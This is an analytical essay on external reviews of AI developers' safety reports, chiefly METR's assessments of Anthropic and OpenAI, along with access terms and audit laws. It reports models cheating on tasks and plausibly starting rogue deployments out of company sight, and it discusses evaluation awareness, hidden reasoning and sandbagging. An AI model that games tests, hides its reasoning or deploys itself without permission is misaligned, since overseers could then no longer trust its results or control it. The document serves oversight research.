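| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Sufficient | Non-critical | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions | Sufficient | Non-critical | Mostly agree |

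METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on all nine pathways and found no critical issues. For two pathways, sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data, it noted that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the sabotage. METR wrote that current systems might conceivably manage such sabotage if a company took no precautions.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about what a model can conceal. Anthropic argued that a model with misaligned goals would have to plan its deception in its written reasoning, where someone would probably notice it. METR thought that a model might instead learn during training to leave such goals out of its reasoning without deliberating about it. Anthropic had, to a limited extent, trained these models in ways that could discourage them from writing down misaligned reasoning.

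METR applied the same argument to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. A model that recognises tests might behave well in them and badly elsewhere. If it can recognise them without reasoning about it in writing, searching its written reasoning won't reveal that it has done so. METR therefore thought Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule out this problem, and that this cast "meaningful doubt" on an argument that relied heavily on Anthropic's alignment tests. METR was less concerned than it might have been because Opus 4 had very limited capabilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

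Anthropic had also cited experiments in which auditors found misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR found these experiments promising but thought they gave little evidence that auditors would find subtle or rare misalignment, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger.

### From 23 issues to 12

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appear. Between the two versions, Anthropic revised its report and answered some points in conversation or in writing.

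That is a good result, since readers got a better report. But METR published only the final version, so readers can't tell from the totals what the other significant issues were. They also can't tell whether Anthropic resolved those issues with new evidence or with clearer wording, which can resolve an issue without any change to the tests.

### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published two versions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, one for the draft it received on 11 February and one for the revised draft of 3 March. METR recommended the first version to readers because it assesses the report as originally received. It published the second because it expected Anthropic to make similar revisions to the public report.

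Both versions agree with Anthropic that the risk from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. They also give almost the same ratings to the report's four general claims.

| Anthropic's claim | February draft | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Agree |
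| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 4. Its limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agree | Agree |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to the evaluation process. METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no dangerous goals but was unsure whether the assessment would have found any that existed. Many of the test scenarios were artificial, and METR expected that the model could recognise them. METR also knew of milder misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For instance, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one of METR's own sets of long software tasks.

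METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and worried that Anthropic's follow-up might have pressured them to change their answers. The sample is small in any case. Even if 16 randomly selected staff had all answered no without prompting, up to 17% of all staff could still hold the opposite view (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

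Publishing both versions lets readers see what changed. METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that it had already treated as resolved. One significant issue was that Anthropic had mostly considered misalignment from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training might also cause it. The other was that Anthropic hadn't clearly stated which capabilities a model would need for sabotage. Anthropic delivered its revised draft six days after METR sent its initial review, and METR mentions no new test of the model in its list of removed issues, so most of the improvement was probably in the argument.

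METR's questions also uncovered two faults in Anthropic's work. Anthropic's automated scan for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, and staff then did a basic manual check of those. Anthropic also told METR that a test of the model's ability to complete a hidden side task had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made the model look slightly less dangerous, but it also, rightly, made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

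### Agreement despite inadequate evidence

In May 2026, METR published its review of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it.

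The evidence again included a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people generally find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself.

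METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only the report's evidence to rely on. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in a key field. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the changes Anthropic planned, METR still found the conclusion right and the evidence for it inadequate. It again advised readers to use the original version.

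METR agreed that the risk was very low, but its review also found that Anthropic's process had produced inadequate evidence. The second finding is more useful for judging whether that process can be trusted with the next model.

### METR's own assessment of four companies

When METR reviews a developer's report, the developer has already chosen the question, the threat model and most of the evidence. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR chose these itself. It asked whether the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment would withstand the company's security and monitoring.

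The four companies gave METR access to their internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR combined this with its own evaluations and public sources to write a private report for each company. It then agreed with each company on what it could disclose and wrote the public report. METR organised its findings around *means* (what harmful actions the agents could take), *motive* (whether they might attempt them) and *opportunity* (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

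METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR did not think the agents could have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company. It expected this to change considerably within months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

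METR's finding is less reassuring than Anthropic's "very low but not negligible", but the two are compatible because a small rogue deployment that the company soon shuts down may add little to the risk of catastrophe. The findings differ partly because Anthropic asked how likely its models were to contribute to a catastrophe, while METR asked how far an agent could get with a rogue deployment.

The companies could not veto the public report, which gave METR more independence than it had in its earlier reviews. But any company could have quietly withdrawn before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether another one did. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.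 It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It said it made several of these choices partly because it needed good working relationships.

The Frontier Risk Report is better evidence about the danger from internal agents than a review of one company's argument would be, because METR gathered much of the evidence itself. But it is not an assessment of how well each company tests, so a company whose own evaluations were poor could have taken part and appeared no worse than the others.

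### The reviews of autumn 2026

Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes, which METR had been arguing since the pilot.

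METR reviewed two sections of this report, with very different access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. thezvi summarized the result in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

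METR had much more information for the section on automated research. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, where they had access to internal data and interviewed staff. They produced a review of Anthropic's section and a separate assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment covers only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

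METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this estimate comes from a combined index of benchmarks, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Productivity at work is not the same as progress in capabilities, but the gap between the 12-fold and 1.9-fold figures is a reason to treat such self-reports cautiously, as METR had advised in May.

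These findings are directly relevant to one of Anthropic's thresholds, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development more closely. In August, the company did not believe its models had reached this point.

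METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed what METR calls the company's early warning threshold. METR's estimate for October helps to explain why it said only "plausibly". Rodriguez gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which includes values well below and well above two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that from her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

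So METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but doubted its answer on whether the threshold had been crossed, which determines whether the company has to act. Similarly, a reviewer of the biology test might agree that the model is not dangerous but still think its true score is 51%.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to accelerate as well. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community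 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions especially frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports uncertainty and some disagreement within METR.

### What does "we agree that the risk is low" establish?

METR's agreement is evidence that the risk was low, because METR is competent and saw material that the public did not. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's evaluations work. METR's definition allows agreement to rest on sources other than the developer's report, and METR named such sources in each of its first three reviews. In 2025 it cited experience with the model's predecessors and the model's own limited capabilities. In March 2026 it cited weeks of public use without a major incident,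 and in May it added its own evaluations.

Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6. Weeks of uneventful use can show afterwards that a release was safe, but not that the developer had good enough reasons for it at the time.

A reviewer's agreement that risk is low may reveal little about the quality of the developer's tests, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that before seeing any results, a reviewer puts the chance that a model has dangerous goals at 2%. A good alignment test would detect such goals nine times out of ten, and a poor test only once in ten. Neither ever raises a false alarm. If the model passes the good test, the chance of dangerous goals falls to about 0.2%. If it passes the poor test, the chance is still about 1.8%. The reviewer would probably call the risk low in both cases, so a reader can't tell from that conclusion which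 test the developer used.

For a more capable model, the reviewer might start with a 30% chance of a problem. Passing the good test would lower that to about 4%, while passing the poor test would lower it only to about 28%. A weak test does little harm while models are too limited to be dangerous, but favourable reviews from that period are no reason to expect the test to be adequate later. METR's "uncertain" on the third Opus 4.6 claim therefore deserves more attention than its overall agreement, because it concerns whether the assessment could have detected the problem.

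METR's severity grades have a similar limitation. METR grades an issue by whether it threatens the report's key conclusion, not by how bad the underlying work is. It might grade the same insensitive test "significant" for a weak model and "critical" for a strong one. Even in May 2026, when METR found the evidence inadequate, it called the individual issues significant in its summary.

Agreement is stronger evidence when it rests on different tests. If METR's tests and Anthropic's support the same conclusion, a mistake in either is less likely to have misled everyone, which is why the Frontier Model Forum values robustness work. But the agreement mainly adds confidence in the conclusion. It also gives some reason to trust Anthropic's evaluations, though not much when almost everyone expected that result.

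Anthropic also had the right to veto the 2026 reviews of its sabotage and misalignment reports, so it could have let only the favourable ones appear. This is less of a worry with METR. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that its Opus 4.6 sabotage review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. And in May, METR published a review that found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

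### Where the reviews fall on the assurance scales

METR did not assign its work to an AI Assurance Level. The placements below are an interpretation of METR's published descriptions, and they are approximate because the levels describe audits of whole companies.

| METR's work | Main basis | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | About ten weeks; unredacted documents, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | AAL-1, for one kind of risk |
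| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | About three weeks; unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | AAL-1, for one kind of risk |
| Automated research section, May 2026 | The report and additional non-public material | AAL-1 at most |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models with their raw reasoning, METR's own tests, non-public information from four companies | AAL-1, with more insight into internal use than that level requires |
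| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal report alone | Below AAL-1 |
| Automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks; internal data and interviews | Access close to AAL-2, on one question |

The last row is the hardest to place. An AAL-2 auditor would also reproduce some of the developer's evaluations and look at its practices more broadly, but the published summary doesn't indicate that METR did either.

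The reviews fit the accounting scale even less well. "We agree that the risk is very low" is worded positively, as a reasonable-assurance conclusion is, but in the first reviews METR mostly read documents and asked questions, which is closer to the work done for limited assurance. Neither label really fits, because "very low" is too vague to be a criterion under the accountants' rules.

METR made one statement in 2025 that an accountant could have examined in the ordinary way. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public version of the pilot report. It had both the full and redacted texts and could compare them line by line.

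## How far can a reviewer rely on what the developer says?

METR was rarely as well placed to check Anthropic's claims as when it compared the two versions of the company's pilot report. Its opinion on the risk also depended on assumptions, such as that Anthropic had not trained Claude Opus 4 to do badly at dangerous tasks. No single document could have settled that, so METR asked the company to confirm it. Auditors call a formal statement that they rely on in this way a *representation*.

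Every review relies partly on what the developer says. A reviewer of the biology test can mark all 200 answers again, but the answers come from the developer's own files. If the developer states that it ran the test only once, a second run in the logs would disprove this, but a reviewer who finds none still cannot be sure, because someone may have deleted the record. Deeper access helps, but even a reviewer with the server's deletion records has to assume that those records are complete. Reviewers therefore need to work out which of the developer's statements their conclusion depends on, and test those.

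### METR's assurance checklist

Near the start of its 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its judgment to depend on. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. The table simplifies six of the questions. The checks in the last column are illustrations and do not come from METR's list.

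| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | Why a false answer would matter | One way to test the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce abilities relevant to Anthropic's thresholds | Low scores would not show what the model could do | Fine-tune the model and see whether the ability returns |
| The model had no undisclosed features that greatly increased its abilities, such as a notepad shared by many copies | METR would be judging a weaker system than the real one | Inspect the tools that staff use internally |
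| The model did not do especially large amounts of computing between one visible token and the next | It could plan without writing anything down | Read the design documents |
| Nobody had trained the written reasoning to please human readers, or penalised the model for reasoning about misbehaviour | Harmless-looking reasoning would prove little | Read the code that sets the rewards |
| Staff had never seen the model sandbag during training, and had run monitoring that should have caught it | The scores could be deliberately low | Plant examples and see whether the monitoring flags them |
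| METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside Anthropic | METR's own tests would understate the model | Compare METR's scores with internal ones on the same tasks |

Several of these questions cover only what Anthropic knew, for instance whether there were "known reasons" to think that the test results would be misleading. A company that had never looked for such reasons could honestly confirm that it knew of none. METR avoided this problem in the question on sandbagging by also requiring Anthropic to confirm that it had looked.

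### The answer that changed

One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which bears on its disagreement with METR about what a model can conceal. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report, and later published information about how it had dealt with this kind of pressure in Opus 4 and two newer models.

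Anthropic found and reported this error itself, so it was most likely an honest mistake. Having someone more senior sign the first answer would not have prevented it. METR's follow-up worked because it asked about the extent of the pressure, so someone went back to the evidence. A reviewer who had only asked Anthropic to confirm its answer would probably have received the same one again.

METR asked for further detail in five areas, including training pressure, and one of the five led to a correction. That is a good reason not to treat the unexamined answers as settled. But five areas are far too few to estimate how often a developer's answers are wrong, especially since METR chose the ones that seemed important to its assessment.

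In another of the five areas, METR had to rely on Anthropic's estimates of how much "effective compute" (the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) had grown from earlier models to Opus 4. A modest increase would suggest that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable. METR said in its review that it could not directly verify the estimates and that they were among the few redacted details it considered material to its assessment. That disclosure is the right way to handle an important claim that nobody outside the company can test.

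### One interview

METR also asked to interview staff who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, so that it could compare those answers with what employees believed. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers in its Slack, and METR could contact volunteers and other employees privately and speak to them one to one. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

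A single interview is weak evidence. If 30% of the suitable employees knew that an answer was wrong and would say so, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 30% chance of exposing the error. Five interviews would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵), and nine would have a 96% chance. But volunteers are not a random sample, and someone who answers a call on the company's Slack may be unusually content or worried. Interviews also fail when everyone shares the mistake. Before Anthropic discovered that its cybersecurity test machines were connected to the internet, its staff would presumably have told any interviewer that the machines were offline.

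METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist. This gives many people a chance to notice errors, but employees who have read the official answers are less independent witnesses. A reviewer can get both independent accounts and the extra check by interviewing employees before they read the checklist.

The best way to check a company's claim is to ask someone outside the company who has separate evidence, as an auditor asks a bank to confirm a cash balance. METR could do something slightly similar, because it got permission to ask Apollo Research what Apollo had observed when testing an early version of Opus 4. For most of the checklist, METR had no such outside source.

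### What each level of access lets a reviewer check

Better access lets a reviewer check some of what the developer says. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three Access Levels, which combine access to the model, information about it, and time. They hope these levels will help define "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define.

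At Access Level 1 (AL1), outsiders get black-box access and minimal information, which Charnock and colleagues suggest for minor updates and low-risk models. At AL2, suggested for models with significant jumps in capability, they get substantial information and grey-box access, for example to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. At AL3, they get comprehensive information and white-box access, including the ability to fine-tune the model. AL3 might suit a step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the outsiders' results. Access Levels describe what the outsider receives, whereas the similarly named AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence the audit supports.

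Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for outsiders who test models, not for reviewers of a developer's testing. They might apply to the biology test roughly as follows.

| Claim | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scores about 46% | Reviewer can rerun the questions, if the developer supplies them | Reviewer can also match the developer's settings | As AL2 |
| Staff brought out the most the model can do | Reviewer can try other prompts | Reviewer can study the developer's methods and results | Reviewer can fine-tune the model |
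| The tested model is the released one | Representation | Reviewer can compare the configurations supplied | Reviewer can compare the models themselves |
| Training did not teach the model to hide its reasoning | Representation | Reviewer can read an account of the training | Reviewer can examine training data and the model's internals |
| The developer disclosed every run | Representation | Representation | Mostly representation |
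| Managers based the release on the results | Representation | Representation | Representation |

The last row is the same at every level because the scheme covers models and technical information, not minutes, messages or interviews. A reviewer of an evaluation process often needs these records and interviews more than access to the model's internals, because fine-tuning a model would not reveal, for example, that one of the biologists had stopped marking after a week.

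Time also limits how much a reviewer can verify. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total; the magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI. There was so much to read that the researchers delegated a lot of the analysis to their own AI agents. They couldn't fully check what these agents told them, and they described the agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

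Developers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees token probabilities can work out parts of a model's architecture, that a malicious evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, and that people who assess several companies may carry know-how from one to another. They think companies can probably manage these risks, for example with temporary accounts and software that lets an evaluator analyse a model without obtaining its weights. But they concede that some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow and cumbersome to use reliably on a large scale.

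### When can a reviewer use the developer's own reviewers?

A developer may already employ people to find fault with its testing. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, for example, wrote its own review of the pilot sabotage report, and Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft. Using such work can save an outside reviewer a lot of time. If an internal team has re-marked all 200 answers in the biology test, the outside reviewer could re-mark a random 20 of them. If the internal team had marked 20 of the 200 answers wrongly, this sample would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of those mistakes.

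Before relying on the team, the reviewer should find out whether its members helped to design or run the test, who can overrule or dismiss them, and whether they recorded what they checked. If the team reports to the head of biology testing and its only record is an email with the words "looks fine", its work gives the reviewer little more assurance than the developer's own statements.

An internal team's criticism deserves more trust than its approval, because an employee who calls a test badly designed gains little and may annoy colleagues. Approval may be right, but it is also easier to give. Drafts are useful because they may contain objections that someone later softened. The outside reviewer should also disclose how far it relied on internal work, since readers may otherwise count one check as two independent ones.

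### Who approves the report?

Even a reviewer who has tested the developer's statements may not be free to publish the result. In 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under one contract, the assessor may publish research from the work if the research is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information without advance permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and anything the assessor discovered by using that model.

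Under these terms, if an assessor finds a serious danger and OpenAI decides not to release the model, the finding remains confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. The public would then be least likely to hear about the reviews that made the most difference. OpenAI calls the extracts illustrative, so other contracts may differ.

The approval process has changed at least one published review. METR disclosed in a note to its post on gpt-oss that it had made one material edit at OpenAI's request. METR had asked OpenAI for clear High criteria, and its description of OpenAI's response mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential, so METR removed the reference. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers can no longer see how OpenAI's account of the criteria developed.

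Anthropic also reviewed METR's text on the pilot report before publication, under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR describes an informal understanding that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. A written clause would give readers more reason to rely on that limit, because an informal understanding works only as long as both sides want it to.

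The terms were more restrictive in a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, in which METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more transparency in future. The evaluators found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI told them that it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified this, so readers of the summary have only OpenAI's word for the repairs.

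OpenAI's two reasons for reviewing publications, confidentiality and accuracy, are reasonable. An assessor can misread an internal log, and CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. But neither reason requires OpenAI to have the power to approve the whole text. A developer could point out errors and ask for specific secrets to be removed, while the reviewer kept the final say on everything else and could state what was missing.

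### Payment

OpenAI pays assessors directly, subsidises their use of its models, or does both. Its rule that payment never depends on the results removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the company. Declining payment, as Transluce has done for its pilot, removes the financial part of that reason, but an organisation that specialises in examining unreleased models still depends on the companies that build them for access.

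Goodfire has closer commercial ties to OpenAI. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's assignment resembles contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but readers of its findings should know about OpenAI's interest. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

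### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its agreements with the four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The published terms, many of which thezvi quotes, differ for each assessor.

| Assessor | Main access | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, for a team of six over four months | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
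| METR | Versions of the model from one training run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Narrower than the survey of misalignment that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | A handful of models, selected alignment evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents, for six weeks | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI |

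METR can set its own priorities within the training run it reviews. Apollo's assignment is the closest to a direct test of a developer's statements, because it starts from four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that anyone monitoring their reasoning could detect it. METR asked Anthropic to confirm some fairly similar claims in 2025 and mostly had to accept the answers. Apollo should be able to check the four claims against training data and intervention records.

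Critics object that this is not what Altman promised. Mother Jones argues that in a truly independent investigation OpenAI would not have the final say over much of the work or set different terms for each assessor. Different terms seem defensible when the tasks differ this much. The final say is a more serious problem, since OpenAI can refuse a request just when an assessor has found something worth pursuing. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

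Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", according to Boise State Public Radio. That may be true even if reviewers have less access than employees do. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to understate its own access, describes it as "not comparable" to an employee's.

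### What employees may tell an assessor

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer may misremember a detail or speak about a project they hardly know. But METR used its interview to check Anthropic's official answers, and that kind of check is much weaker if the company has to endorse what the employee said. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month. If OpenAI will not attest to this and Apollo cannot find the records, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

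Employees also have to come forward. Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore cannot use this channel to contradict the company privately.

In October 2026, a dispute became public over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether that was justified but thinks the dismissals may discourage others from sharing information. Koch (2026), who works with whistleblowers at AI companies, argues in *The White House wants AI companies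 to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of letting these companies supervise themselves.

The three former employees allege that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left, and that no colleague could give him a good reason why they had to. On access, OpenAI still says that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

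Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who work with assessors now have reason to be unsure what they may say. A developer could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing with the assessor on a written list of topics that employees may discuss without asking permission, and sending it to all staff.

### What Transluce will be able to check

OpenAI has made a specific claim about its alignment evaluations that Transluce could examine. In December 2026, OpenAI described a study of whether its alignment tests predict how models behave in real use. Models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, and OpenAI concludes that the tests are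 still informative for comparing models.

If OpenAI's comparison is right, it is some of the best available evidence that the tests are valid. For now, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of it, because the comparison depends on records of real use that only OpenAI holds. Transluce does not list these records among the material it will receive. It could judge whether the test scenarios are realistic and the scoring is sound, and still have to trust OpenAI about the comparison.

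Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. In its report, Transluce will state what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions according to the AEF-1 standard. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

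The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than any redaction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception in a newer internal one, the committee would learn of both findings, but the public would learn only of the first. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of further work after the pilot, in early 2027, when Transluce should also get information on how test results affect release decisions. Transluce could then begin to check OpenAI's claims about that effect, which rest on the developer's word at all three Access Levels.

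## What do laws and company commitments require?

OpenAI can decide what Transluce sees because no US state yet requires a frontier developer to give an auditor access. Illinois will be the first to require it, in 2028. California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one, and New York has no audit requirement. In the EU, developers who sign a voluntary code agree to have outsiders test their models. A separate EU law requires large online platforms to undergo full audits.

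| Text | What outsiders must review | Criteria | Design or effectiveness | Level of assurance | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks | The law and the developer's own framework | Both, but for no stated period | Not stated | A summary and a redacted audit report |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing, but it regulates audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law | Recognised standards, where suitable ones exist | Both, within the scope of the audit | Not stated | A register of auditors, but no audit reports |
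| California SB 813 | Nothing, but the state will designate expert auditors | Criteria for choosing auditors, due by 2028 | Not stated | Not stated | The criteria for choosing auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | None | Not stated | Not stated | No audit report |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | The model itself, through outside testing | The code's rules for testing | Neither, since outsiders test the model | Not stated | Summaries, where necessary |
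| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | A platform's compliance with its legal duties | The Act, and any codes the platform has joined | Both | Reasonable | The audit report, without confidential parts |

None of the texts written for AI specifies a level of assurance.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement begins a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

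The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incidents covered include expert-level help with a biological weapon, so a test like the one in the biology example would be part of what the company has to manage.

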